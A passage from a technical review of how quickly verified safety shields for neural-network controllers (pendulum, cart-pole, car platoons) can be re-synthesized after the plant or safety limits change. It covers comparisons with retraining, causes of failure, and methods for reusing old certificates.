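| Platoon of eight cars | 1,165 s | 1,217 s |

On the other twelve, synthesis was faster and took from under a minute to about ten minutes. But three of the four timed changes involved the pendulum and the cart-pole, where synthesis was slower.

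Synthesis was faster for the changed environments, even though the algorithm starts from zero in both cases. It took 1,107 seconds for the original pendulum but only 581 and 483 for the changed ones, and 998 seconds for the original cart-pole but 239 for the one with a longer pole. The difference may come from the number of programs in each shield. The original pendulum shield contains three programs and the original cart-pole shield four, whereas each shield for a changed environment contains only one, so the synthesizer evidently didn't have to split the initial set. The larger networks may have helped by supplying better example actions.

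If so, the short times come partly from favourable conditions that might not hold for a different change. If re-synthesis had taken as long as first-time synthesis, the 1,500 seconds of training would have been only about 1.4 times as long for the pendulum and 1.5 times as long for the cart-pole. An engineer planning for an unknown change should expect re-synthesis to take anywhere from four to nearly twenty minutes on 2019 hardware.

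### What later papers found

Shi and colleagues came closest to a replication when they ran the 2019 tool on eight control systems and compared it with Aegis. Two of the systems were pendulums with a 30° limit, one 1 metre long and the other 1.5 metres. Without a shield, the networks failed in 41 and 166 of 1,000 runs, respectively. With shields from the 2019 tool, the networks never failed on any of the eight systems.

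This supports the safety result, though less independently than it might seem. The counts for the 30° pendulum (41), the quadcopter (182) and one of the cart-poles (47) exactly match the 2019 figures. Three exact matches are very unlikely unless the two studies shared networks or random seeds, and Shi and colleagues did use the default settings from the 2019 code. They also trained a separate network for each system, including the 1.5-metre pendulum, so the experiment does not show how well an old network controls a new plant or how long it takes to synthesize a shield for that combination.

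The 2019 tool did less well in a later test by Xiong and Jagannathan, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ran the tool on 20 benchmarks with linear dynamics and random disturbances, and on 13 of them it found no verified controller within an hour. The benchmarks are five systems, each tested on its own and in stacks of two, four and eight copies with slightly different parameters. The largest stack has 224 state variables, and a degree-four polynomial in that many variables has about 110 million coefficients. The result is weak evidence about a single pendulum, but it means the times of a few minutes can't be extrapolated to large systems.

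An experiment in the same paper is directly relevant to using an old network as an oracle. Xiong and Jagannathan trained one pendulum network with a reward for safety only, and another with an additional reward for keeping the pendulum moving. They fitted 50 linear programs to each network and tried to verify them with the 2019 tool. The tool verified 35 of the programs fitted to the safety-only network and none of those fitted to the other.

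Their explanation is that imitation works well only when the network's objective agrees with the safety requirement. After the requirement changes, the old network's objective probably no longer agrees with it. The network learned to reach its destination or stay upright under the old rules, and nothing in its training reflects the new obstacle or limit. Penalizing unsafe states and repeatedly splitting the initial set help counter this, but both take time. Even with the safety-only network, 30% of the programs failed verification.

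Xiong and Jagannathan therefore stopped using the network as an oracle and instead compute their programs with a linear-quadratic regulator. This standard method takes the matrices of a linear model and returns the linear controller that minimizes a weighted combination of deviation and effort. Randomly varying the weights and the model's matrices produces a family of ten controllers. A search then picks one of them for each block of 100 time steps, and an analysis of the reachable states checks that the sequence is safe. This took 0.82 seconds on average for the pendulum and 1.24 seconds for the cart-pole.

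They did not time a change of environment, but nothing in this calculation depends on the network or the old shield, so a heavier pendulum is just a new input. On that reasoning, re-synthesis for a small system could take about a second instead of several minutes. However, the guarantee covers only linear models, with any nonlinearity treated as part of a bounded disturbance, and only a fixed number of steps, 500 for both of these systems, whereas the 2019 invariants apply to nonlinear polynomial models and have no time limit.

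Aegis also starts from a linear-quadratic regulator. Shi and colleagues argue that a safe program would be misled by imitating an unsafe network, so they improve the program using the environment's reward. They report that Aegis synthesizes shields 3.0 times as fast as the 2019 tool. If the same factor applied to the four timed changes, the new shields would take 80 to 194 seconds to synthesize.

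Part of that saving comes from proving less. Aegis proves that its linear program is safe for a linear approximation of the plant. But its shield overrides the network only when the network's action differs from the program's by more than a threshold, which is 0.22 in the pendulum example. Aegis chooses this threshold by counting violations in simulation, and the proof doesn't cover a long series of network actions that each stay just within it. The shield in the 2019 design checks every action against a proved invariant. The two times therefore aren't equivalent for an engineer who needs to restore a proof after a change, not just get good test results.

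Zhu's later work, *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023), removes the shield and instead trains a short program to do the whole task, then verifies that program directly. If the proof fails, the tool measures how far the computed reachable states violate the requirement and adjusts the program's numerical parameters to reduce the violation. Verification took 0.95 seconds for a pendulum and 8.97 seconds for a cart-pole, and neither program needed adjustment. These times exclude the initial training and cover a smaller set of starting states, with pendulum angles within about 6° of upright, compared with 20° in the 2019 example.

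Wang and Zhu did not test a change of environment either. However, their adjustment loop takes an existing program as input, so an engineer could in principle give it the old program and the new equations. That would be re-synthesis from an existing controller, which the 2019 algorithm does not attempt. Wang and Zhu's *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* extends the approach to tasks that repeat forever, such as driving back and forth between two points, by training and verifying a separate policy for each leg. Here too the policies are new, so no old network is kept under a new shield.

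Another kind of shield, *model predictive shielding*, needs no synthesis step after a change. At every time step, it simulates a backup controller and lets the network act only if the backup could still recover afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) tested this on a cart-pole that had to run for longer than in training. The network alone was almost never safe over the longer run, but with the shield it was always safe. The cart and pole did not change, so this is a milder test than lengthening the pole would be. If the plant changed, the simulation would still need new equations. The shield also adds computation at every step.

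### Retraining in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning, the other side of the comparison, has changed more. In 2019, training for control tasks usually ran a few simulations at a time on a CPU and sent the results to a GPU, which trained the network. Newer simulators run thousands of copies of the environment at once on the GPU, which removes the slow transfers between the two.

*MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports that most tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard simulated benchmark that includes the cart-pole, trained in under ten minutes on a single graphics card. *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles* (2025) trained a controller to hold an underwater vehicle's position and orientation in three dimensions. Training finished within minutes on an RTX 4060, a consumer graphics card, with up to 4,096 simulations in parallel. The title of *Learning Sim-to-Real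 Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) indicates that even walking robots, which are much harder to control than a pendulum, no longer need long training runs.

Some tasks still take longer. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) reports that training one network for many robot tasks takes hours on a single graphics card, down from days or weeks on thousands of processor cores. But the systems in the 2019 experiments are among the easier ones.

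Compared with ten minutes (600 seconds) of training, synthesizing the cart-pole's new shield in 239 seconds would still be 2.5 times faster, while the 581 seconds for the heavier pendulum would be about equal. Since ten minutes is an upper limit for most of the tasks, the simplest ones may well train faster than the 2019 tool can synthesize a shield. Synthesis has therefore largely lost its 2.6- to 6.3-fold speed advantage over training for small systems, if one compares the 2019 synthesis times with current training times.

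That comparison is unfair to synthesis, which ran on a 2019 desktop processor. The random search consists of simulated runs, so it could use the same parallel simulators as the training. The one-second times from Xiong and Jagannathan show how much time a different algorithm can save, at least for linear models. A fair test would time both methods on the same current hardware in the same changed environment, and would also time further training of the old network.

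Speed also matters less than the 2019 comparison implies, because a retrained network still lacks a proof. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) comes closest to closing this gap. It uses training algorithms designed to keep a measured cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. On one navigation task, training with 8,000 parallel simulations reached rewards comparable to the standard setup's in much less time and complied better with the limit. For a four-legged robot, training with 4,000 simulations matched the standard setup's reward, and 8,000 exceeded it.

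Such limits apply to averages over many runs, so a network can stay below the limit and still cause a collision in a particular run. An operator who retrains therefore still has to spend time building a new shield. For the heavier pendulum, building a shield for the old network would take 581 seconds with the 2019 tool, while retraining for ten minutes first would bring the total to nearly 1,200 seconds.

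The operator can also do both at once, using the new shield to protect the old network as soon as the shield is ready and switching to the retrained network later under the same shield. Fast retraining is most useful when the old network is poorly suited to the new environment. For example, the shield kept the car from hitting the added obstacle, but the old network still steered towards it, and a few minutes of training could teach the network to go around.

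## When does re-synthesis fail?

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* reports a new shield for every change tested, so evidence about failure comes from the algorithm itself, the paper's other experiments and later work. The synthesizer may never return a shield, or may return one that is correct for the model but of little use on the real machine.

### No controller can keep the changed plant safe

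Some changes make the safety requirement impossible to meet, as when g rises above 2.2 in the one-variable system. The same can happen with a pendulum whose motor has limited torque. Suppose the rod is 1 metre long with a 1-kilogram mass at its tip, and the motor can apply at most 5 newton-metres. When the rod is at rest and leaning at 20°, gravity pulls it outwards with a torque of 3.4 newton-metres, so the motor can push it back.

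When the mass is 1.5 kilograms, gravity's torque at 20° is 5.03 newton-metres, slightly more than the motor can apply. The rod starts to fall, and gravity's torque keeps growing until the rod is horizontal. No program can recover it, so no shield can cover an initial set that includes this state. A change to the unsafe set can also make re-synthesis impossible. If an obstacle blocks the whole road and the car is too close to stop, the car will hit it under any controller.

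Here, comparing two torques proves that the task is impossible. The 2019 synthesizer searches only for shields, not for such proofs.

### A safe controller exists, but the sketch can't express it

The engineer fixes the form of the program and the certificate in advance, and a form that is too simple can rule out every solution. Zhu and colleagues tested this by varying the degree of the polynomial E, with a limit of two hours:

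| System | State variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | none found | 22.6 s | 23.6 s |
| Self-driving car | 4 | none found | 24 s | 25.1 s |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 172.9 s | 540.2 s | none found |

For the pendulum and the car, synthesis failed after two hours at degree 2 but succeeded in less than half a minute at degree 4. This can happen because the only bounded region that a degree-two polynomial in two state variables can enclose is an ellipse. Suppose the Segway's angle and angular velocity could still start as high as 20 but were limited to 25 instead of 30. The starting states and the limits would then both form squares, so averaging any working degree-two polynomial with its rotations and mirror images would give a working circle. But a circle that contains the starting square has a radius of at least 28.3, which exceeds the limit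 of 25, so no degree-two polynomial works, whatever the program. The degree-four curve η⁴ + ω⁴ = 2 · 20⁴ also passes through the corners of the starting square, but it stays within the limits because neither variable exceeds 23.8.

So a polynomial degree that worked before can fail under a tighter limit. Raising the degree adds little synthesis time for a small system. It also tends to give a larger invariant, which restricts the network less. Going from degree 4 to degree 8 cut the pendulum's interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. However, the shield then has to evaluate a longer polynomial at every step, which raised the extra running time for the car from 7% to 27%.

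Re-synthesis can also fail because the form of the program is too simple. Zhu and colleagues write that a single safe linear program is difficult, if not impossible, to find for a version of the pendulum problem in which the angle may not exceed 23°. Their tool instead split the initial set and combined three linear programs. Splitting can also help when the invariant's degree is too low, because each invariant then has to contain only some of the starting states. But the tool does not raise the degree by itself, so the engineer has to choose it.

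### The problem is too large for the solver

The platoon shows the opposite difficulty. Degree 2 was enough, but at degree 8 the solver ran out of time. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has C(n+d, d) monomials, the products of powers of the variables that it adds together. Each has a coefficient that the solver must find:

| State variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
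| 2 | 6 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 15 | 70 | 495 |
| 16 | 153 | 4,845 | 735,471 |

Besides the coefficients, the solver has to find a Gram matrix to prove that a polynomial is a sum of squares. This matrix has one row for each monomial of up to half the polynomial's degree. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron, 2026) gives the general formula. With 16 variables, the matrix has 17 rows at degree 2, 153 at degree 4 and 4,845 at degree 8. The largest of these has 11.7 million separate entries, and factorizing it once takes about 32,000 times as much arithmetic as factorizing the 153-row matrix. These sizes assume linear dynamics, and nonlinear dynamics make the matrices larger.

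Measured times don't closely follow the number of coefficients. From degree 2 to degree 4, the number of coefficients for the platoon increased 32-fold, but the time only tripled. For the pendulum, tripling the number of coefficients added one second, so most of its 23 seconds is probably fixed overhead. The formula makes the failure at degree 8 unsurprising, but an engineer can't use it to predict how long a particular proof will take.

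A change can make the problem larger and harder than the one the tool originally solved. A ninth car would bring the platoon to 18 variables and raise the number of degree-four coefficients from 4,845 to 7,315. If the self-driving car has to avoid a moving obstacle, the obstacle's position and velocity in the plane add four variables, and the number of coefficients rises from 70 to 495.

The 2019 tool handled 16 and 18 variables at degree 4. But Xiong and Jagannathan describe the scalability limits of shielding methods as significant, which they attribute to verification taking more computation as the objective becomes more complex and as the number of dimensions grows.

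### The search may never end, and failure has no clear cause

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not terminate. It halves the box of starting states after each failed proof, and there is no limit on how small the box can get or how many boxes the algorithm may need.

In the one-variable system with g = 2.5, for example, the motor can hold deviations of up to 0.8. At best, the synthesizer covers those and then picks an uncovered starting state, such as x = 0.9. It tries to find a safe program for a box around 0.9, fails, halves the box and fails again. The halving never ends because every box contains 0.9, and no program can keep the system safe from there.

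A sketch that is too simple can produce the same endless halving. Zhu and colleagues suggest that if even a tiny box fails, the network may be unsafe from that starting state, or the sketch may not be expressive enough. The algorithm has no test to tell these apart. A failed proof also doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because the solver has only ruled out certificates of one form for one program.

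The random search can also miss a safe program that the sketch allows. Zhu and colleagues tried to directly train a linear program to keep the pendulum upright using only actions between −1 and 1, but failed despite much tuning of learning rates and rewards. They quickly found a program that worked when they used the neural network as an oracle. An operator who had seen only the failed attempts might have concluded that the motor was too weak to keep the pendulum upright.

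A proof can fail even when the program is safe. Wang and Zhu's tool computes an outer estimate of the states a system can reach, so a proof may fail because the program is unsafe, because the estimate is too loose, or because of states between two time steps that training never sampled. On 7 of their 14 benchmarks, the first proof failed although the programs had performed well in tests. They attribute these failures to approximation errors. All seven programs passed after the tool adjusted their parameters. In other cases, the adjustments may stop improving the program before the proof succeeds, because verification is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can settle every case.

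The ambiguity matters to an operator waiting for a new shield because the remedies conflict. Raising the degree helps if the sketch is too simple but makes matters worse if the solver is overloaded. If no safe controller exists, changing the degree does not help, and the operator should restrict or repair the machine instead. For small systems, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can help determine whether a safe controller exists, because it computes which states a controller could keep safe. Zhu and colleagues put its practical limit at about five state variables, which would include the pendulum, the cart-pole and the car but neither platoon.

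Despite the termination problem, the algorithm reportedly works well in practice, and it finished on all fifteen original benchmarks. But someone had chosen suitable sketches for those benchmarks beforehand, which may not be possible after an unexpected change.

### The old network no longer suits the environment

A correct shield can still be a poor solution if it has to override the network constantly. In the experiments with changed environments, each of the 1,000 runs lasted 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, so each row below covers 5 million decisions:

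| Change | Interventions | Share of steps | Interventions per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, longer pole | 8 | 0.0002% | 3 |
| Pendulum, longer | 7,060 | 0.14% | 93 |
| Pendulum, heavier | 8,748 | 0.17% | 114 |
| Self-driving car, added obstacle | 108,320 | 2.2% | 534 |

For the cart-pole, leaving the network alone is clearly sensible. The car's shield intervened about 108 times in each 50-second run.

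Zhu and colleagues explain a similar pattern in the eight-car platoon. The shield corrects an unsafe action, the network proposes another at the next step, and this continues until the cars reach a state that the network can handle. A long series of interventions may therefore come from one repeated mistake by the network. The program can also cause unnecessary interventions. In their oscillator benchmark, only 74% of the 93,703 interventions prevented an unsafe action. They attribute the rest to the heavy penalty on unsafe states, which puts the program's safety ahead of its similarity to the network.

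The paper gives no performance figures for the changed environments, so how much this hurts the car's performance is unknown. In the original car problem, which used a smaller network, the shielded network took 146 steps on average to reach a steady state and the program alone took 514. The shielded network's average should move towards 514 as the program takes over more of the driving.

The number of interventions is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The original car's shield intervened only 236 times, but the car's degree-four shield intervened 128,851 times in the experiment on degrees, for which the paper mentions no obstacle. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Some of the 108,320 interventions might therefore have occurred even without the obstacle.

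Before the change, an engineer can measure how often the shield intervenes as a baseline. If interventions become much more frequent after the change and cluster in the same part of the state space, the network is probably repeating a mistake that more training could remove. A few scattered interventions are no reason to retrain.

### The proof covers a model of the plant

Everything so far concerns the equations that the engineer gives the synthesizer. If the real plant behaves differently from these equations, the shield may not keep it safe, even though the proof is valid.

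Euler's method is one source of error. Suppose a plant with ẋ = x + u is controlled by the program u = −4.5x in steps of half a second. Euler's method gives x′ = −0.75x, so deviations appear to shrink by a quarter at each step, and E = x² − 4 satisfies the non-increase condition. The exact solution, with the action held constant during the step, is x′ = −1.27x, so the deviations actually grow by 27% per step and the plant becomes unsafe even though the program has a valid proof.

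With the 0.01-second steps that Zhu and colleagues use, both calculations give 0.965x. The danger is greatest for plants that move fast relative to the time step, so making a plant faster can invalidate an approximation that was adequate before. Zhu and colleagues reply that more precise Runge-Kutta methods exist. These evaluate the equations at several points within a step, which can produce much larger polynomials. For a pendulum model with a cubic term and a degree-four E, the standard fourth-order method would raise the degree of E(s′) from 12 to 36 and the number of possible monomials from 91 to 703.

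The certificate also doesn't cover what happens between steps. This hardly matters for the Segway, because at less than 30° per second its angle changes by at most about 0.3° in 0.01 seconds, and a slightly tighter limit can make up for that. Wang and Zhu's tool avoids the problem by computing the states reached throughout each step.

Taylor expansions cause errors that depend on the angle. Replacing sin η with η − η³/6 gives a result that is 0.07% too low at 30° and 7.5% too low at 90°, so the model is accurate within the Segway's limit but underestimates gravity near the original limit. The error in the sine is at most 0.08 up to 90°, and setting the paper's disturbance term large enough to cover it would extend the proof to the true equation. The paper presents this term as a general way to account for noise and unmodelled dynamics, but wider bounds make a certificate harder to find.

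The bounds on the disturbance are estimates, which Zhu and colleagues expect to get from a fitted normal distribution. A normal distribution has no largest value, so the disturbance will sometimes exceed any finite bound. If the disturbance at each step is independent, it exceeds three standard deviations about once in 370 steps, or every 3.7 seconds at 100 steps per second. At the same rate, it exceeds five standard deviations about every five hours and six about every two months. Real gusts last for many steps and may be stronger than a normal distribution predicts. Exceeding the bound once doesn't necessarily lead to an unsafe state, but the proof no longer rules one out.

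### The solver's certificate may be slightly wrong

Even for the model, the proof depends on numerical software. Sum-of-squares solvers use rounded numbers and stop when their equations hold closely enough, typically to within 10⁻⁸, so the result is close to a proof but may not be one. Roux (2025), in *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications*, describes a published degree-six polynomial that was offered as an inductive invariant for a short program with two variables but was not invariant.

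Such errors also occur elsewhere. In *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017) tested 18 proposed loop invariants, which are sets of states that a repeating program should never leave, much like a shield's invariant. Three of the 18 were false, with counterexamples that were easy to find.

The method checks the solver's output. It finds the largest difference δ between the coefficients of the required polynomial and those of the sum of squares that the solver returned. If the Gram matrix has s rows, the method then subtracts s·δ from each diagonal entry. If the reduced matrix is still positive semidefinite, an exact sum of squares exists close to the one the solver returned, and the inequality is true. This test takes one matrix factorization, with a bound on its rounding error. For the platoon at degree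 4, with 153 rows and δ at 10⁻⁸, the method subtracts only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

This check adds very little to the solver's running time. Doing it inside Coq, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof, costs more:

| Loop invariant problem | Solver and check outside Coq, 2017 | With Coq, 2017 | With Coq, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, degree 8 | 0.13 s | 10.5 s | 7.5 s |
| 3 variables, degree 8 | 0.73 s | 22.7 s | 13.6 s |
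| 4 variables, degree 8 | 2.4 s | 58.0 s | 45.0 s |

The later times come from *ValidSDP* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2023). For small systems, then, validation would add seconds to a re-synthesis that takes minutes. But validation doesn't always succeed. In 2017 the Coq version proved 7 of the 18 invariants within 15 minutes each. Eight of the others were not known to be false, and at least three of those were in fact true.

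Zhu and colleagues generate their certificates with a numerical solver, Mosek, and describe no such check. Their unsafe-set and initial-set conditions may well hold with some margin. For example, in the 23° pendulum problem, only one of the three printed invariants contains the starting state at 20° and 20° per second. Its polynomial is about −5.6 there, which is far from zero compared with typical solver errors.

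The non-increase condition is more sensitive to numerical error. If the program can hold the plant still at some state, then s′ = s there and E(s) − E(s′) is exactly zero. In the one-variable system the difference is 0.75x², which is zero at x = 0. An error of −10⁻⁸ in its constant term would make the inequality false, and the check, which needs some margin, would reject it. Monniaux (2009) showed in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* that reducing polynomial inequalities to this kind of optimization generally produces problems without such a margin, which numerical methods have trouble solving.

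An engineer can avoid this by checking a weaker condition on the finished certificate, namely that no step leaves the invariant. In the one-variable example,

−E(x′) = ½ · (−E(x)) + 2 + 0.25x².

Whenever E(x) is at most zero, the right-hand side is at least 2, so E(x′) is at most −2. This inequality is enough for safety and has a large margin. Martin-Dorel and Roux's loop invariants use the same kind of condition. But moving the boundary to another level of E after a later change requires the original, stricter condition.

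Exact fractions are the other way to remove rounding errors. Martin-Dorel and Roux warn that this can require far more computation, because the denominators may grow enormously. Henrion and colleagues construct exact certificates by rounding the solver's output to fractions. They compensate for the remaining error in each inequality with a constant, then adjust the unknown polynomial to absorb those constants. Their method doesn't require the numerical matrix to have a margin.

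The method needs bounded sets, and a shield's unsafe set is usually unbounded, so an engineer applying the method to a shield would first have to restrict the problem to a bounded region. The sets also need a suitable description. For example, a starting box can be described by quadratic inequalities such as η² ≤ 400, but not by the equivalent pair −20 ≤ η ≤ 20. The stricter non-increase condition would still cause trouble at a resting state, because E(s) − E(s′) is zero there for every E and no adjustment can absorb an error.

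### Four successes and no reported failures

The only direct evidence about changed environments is the four timed changes and the tighter limit for the Segway. The plants changed by only 0.15 metres in length or 0.3 kilograms in mass. All the tests ran in simulation.

Zhu and colleagues report no failed attempts at re-synthesis, and they did not make any change progressively larger until the tool failed. We therefore don't know how large a change the tool can handle, even for the pendulum. Their four successes are also only weak evidence of a low failure rate. If the tool failed on half of all changes, four random changes would still all succeed one time in sixteen, and these four were not chosen at random.

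## Can parts of the old proof be reused?

The 2019 algorithm computes every new certificate from scratch, even when a change affects only a small part of the state space. Two later methods keep most of the old proof. Lutz and colleagues handle a region where the plant starts to behave in an unknown way. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles a new obstacle. Both methods use a neural network as the certificate and prove a neural policy safe directly, without a programmatic shield, so their results are evidence about whether proofs can be reused, but don't show how fast an engineer could update a shield. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can also use the old safe set as the starting point for computing the new one.

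### When the plant changes in one known region

Lutz and colleagues illustrate their method, VeRecycle, with a robot in a warehouse of nine rooms, arranged three by three. The floor is slippery, so the same action can have different results. Someone then spills water in one room. The operator knows which room is wet, but not whether the water will make the robot skid, stop it or hardly affect it. VeRecycle calculates how much of the old guarantee still holds whatever the water does.

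Because the motion is random, the guarantee is a probability: the robot reaches its target without hitting a wall with probability at least ρ. The certificate C assigns a non-negative number to every state and meets three conditions:

- C(s) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
- C(s) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the target, either C falls on average by at least some fixed amount in the next step, or C is already at least 1/(1 − ρ).

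For ρ = 0.88, 1/(1 − ρ) is about 8.3. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or less and never rises on average reaches 8.3 with probability at most 1/8.3, or 0.12, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. So the robot hits a wall with probability at most 0.12. C also can't keep falling forever, so in all other cases the robot eventually reaches the target.

The same argument limits how often the robot enters the changed region. If m is the infimum of C over that region, meaning the lowest value C takes or approaches there, the robot enters it with a probability of at most 1/m. VeRecycle in effect counts every entry as a failure, so the guarantee that survives is

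ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

In one example, the robot has to move from the middle room to the room beside it, and the spill is in a corner room next to the target. VeRecycle lowers the guarantee from 0.88 to 0.70. By the formula, the lowest value of C in the wet room must be about 3.3, since 1 − 1/3.3 is 0.70. The robot has no reason to enter that room, but the old certificate only proves that it stays out with probability 0.70.

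If m is below 1, no guarantee remains, because 1/m is greater than 1 and does not constrain a probability. At m = 1, the remaining guarantee is zero.

Lutz and colleagues prove that the old certificate cannot give a higher threshold without more information about the new dynamics. For example, the water might stop the robot wherever it enters the puddle. C would then stay constant there instead of falling, so the third condition could hold only if C were already high enough throughout the room.

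The method therefore suits only local changes. A heavier pendulum moves differently in every state, including the initial states, where C is at most 1, so the formula gives no useful guarantee. Of the four timed changes in the 2019 experiments, only the added obstacle is local.

A similar argument works for a programmatic shield. If its polynomial E is positive throughout the changed region, a system that starts inside the invariant never enters that region, so the old proof still holds whatever happens there. If the region overlaps the invariant, the level-set shortcut can sometimes exclude the region.

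### How much VeRecycle keeps

Finding the exact infimum of a neural network is hard, so VeRecycle bounds it using interval bound propagation. This technique passes a range of inputs through the network, one layer at a time, and returns lower and upper bounds on the output. The lower bound gives a threshold that is certain to be valid. The upper bound shows how much higher the threshold could be, so the engineer knows whether splitting the region into smaller boxes is worth the time.

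Lutz and colleagues tested 63 tasks, combining nine trips between rooms with seven possible locations of the change. They compared VeRecycle with three uses of a standard tool for neural certificates, which they told to treat the changed room as unsafe:

| Method | Average time | Average guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 0.33 s | 0.59 |
| Standard tool checks VeRecycle's threshold | 9.2 s | 0.59 |
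| Standard tool starts from the old certificate | 192 s | 0.62 |
| Standard tool starts from scratch | 919 s | 0.51 |

VeRecycle was about 2,800 times as fast as certification from scratch. It also kept a higher guarantee on average, since a fresh search doesn't always find a good certificate. The third row is the most relevant to shields. Starting from the old certificate took about a fifth as long as starting from scratch and gave a better result, which supports the idea that the 2019 synthesizer could also benefit from starting with its old numbers.

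The guarantee VeRecycle can keep depends on the quality of the old certificate. Lutz and colleagues call a certificate tight if C is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every room except the start and the target. Only two of the nine trips had a tight certificate. On those, VeRecycle kept a guarantee of 0.65 on average, against 0.64 for the tool that started from the old certificate. On the other seven, whose certificates were loose, VeRecycle kept 0.58 and the other tool 0.61. In one example with a loose certificate, further training raised the surviving guarantee from 0.70 to 0.82.

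A loose certificate is adequate until the environment or the safety requirement changes. The original proof holds even if C is low in rooms the robot never visits, so training does little to raise it there. Lutz and colleagues suggest that future training methods could be designed to produce certificates that preserve more of the guarantee after a change.

VeRecycle is more useful when the robot has several ways to reach its goal. The robot crosses the warehouse in a series of trips, each with its own policy and certificate, and the whole route's guarantee is the product of the trips' guarantees. After the spill, VeRecycle recalculates every trip's guarantee, and the original route's guarantee falls to zero. A standard shortest-path algorithm then picks the best remaining route. Its guarantee is 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.34, and no network needs retraining.

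A guarantee of 0.34 is weak, although the robot's actual success rate may be much higher. Multiplying the guarantees for each trip gives a low figure for any long route, and even four trips at 0.88 give only 0.60. Over the seven possible locations of the change, VeRecycle's average guarantee for the whole route was 0.38, compared with 0.20 for certification from scratch and 0.42 for starting from the old certificates. It did worst when the change was in a room next to the target, where its guarantee was 0.24, compared with 0.40 for starting from the old certificates. Both trips into the target room had loose certificates, which lowered the guarantee for every route.

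### Repairing the certificate around a new obstacle

VeRecycle never changes the policy, so it can't help if the policy steers into a new obstacle. Lv and colleagues change the certificate and, if necessary, the policy, but only inside a box around the obstacle, called the repair region. By default, this region extends past the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's width, so an obstacle between 2 and 3 gets a repair region from 0 to 5. A new certificate B_new applies inside the region, while the old policy and the old certificate B remain in use everywhere else.

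These are barrier certificates like the ones in the 2019 shields, with a slightly different third condition, B(s′) ≤ λ·B(s), where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. When B is negative, it can rise towards zero but not past it.

Two valid certificates don't automatically combine into one. The system might leave the box at a state where B is positive, and the old proof doesn't guarantee safety from there. Lv and colleagues therefore calculate where the system can enter or leave the box, and require every crossing to satisfy the third condition too. They can multiply B_new by any positive number α to bring the two certificates onto the same scale, because B_new remains valid.

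Suppose λ is 0.5 on both sides. Just before the system enters the box, B can be as low as −4, and just after, B_new is at most −1. The entry condition is −α ≤ 0.5 · (−4), so α must be at least 2. Just before the system leaves, B_new can be as low as −2, and just after, B is at most −3. The exit condition is −3 ≤ 0.5 · α · (−2), so α can be at most 3. Any α from 2 to 3 satisfies both conditions. With other numbers, the two limits could conflict. The check would then fail even for a safe system, because safety only requires each certificate to be zero or negative at the state the system moves to.

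Unlike a single barrier certificate, this check requires the engineer to compute which states the system can reach in order to find the crossings.

The repair tries three methods, starting with the one that needs the least computation. The first keeps the policy and changes only the last layer of the certificate's network. The earlier layers stay fixed and turn a state s into a list of features φ(s), which the last layer adds up with weights w. B_new is therefore w·φ(s), and all three conditions are linear in w, so a linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimization, can find the weights. The 2019 synthesizer relies on the same property to find E.

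A linear program can handle only finitely many conditions, so Lv and colleagues impose the conditions on a grid of states, with a margin. If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within η of a grid point, then keeping the function at or below −L·η at the grid points keeps it at or below zero everywhere. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for a pendulum, which has two variables, and 100 million for a cart-pole, which has four.

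If no weights satisfy all the conditions, the linear program returns the smallest total violation. The next method adjusts the policy to reduce that violation, solves the linear program again, and repeats until the violation reaches zero or time runs out. The last resort is to train a new policy and certificate from scratch, but only inside the box.

### What the repair actually reuses

Lv and colleagues tested the repair on two textbook systems (B1 and B2), a car that has to gather momentum to climb a hill, and a pendulum. They added five obstacles one at a time, at random positions. For comparison, they also retrained a policy and a certificate for the whole state space after each one, with a two-hour limit.

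| System | Retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, later obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 to 15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 54 s, then 11 s each |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28 to 29 s |
| Pendulum | none within 7,200 s | 932 s | 83 to 86 s |

The repair succeeded in all 20 cases, whereas retraining succeeded in only three, the first obstacles for B1, B2 and the mountain car. The paper's abstract gives an average speed-up of 17.3, which is the mean of the ratios in those three cases (22.3, 26.1 and 3.5). Dividing the total times instead gives 9.0.

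Neither number includes the 17 cases in which retraining ran out of time. In those, the repair was at least 7.7 times as fast and often several hundred times as fast. But the comparison may overstate the repair's advantage, because the retraining baseline always starts from scratch. Lv and colleagues tried higher learning rates, which made every run fail, but as in the 2019 experiments, they did not time further training of the old policy.

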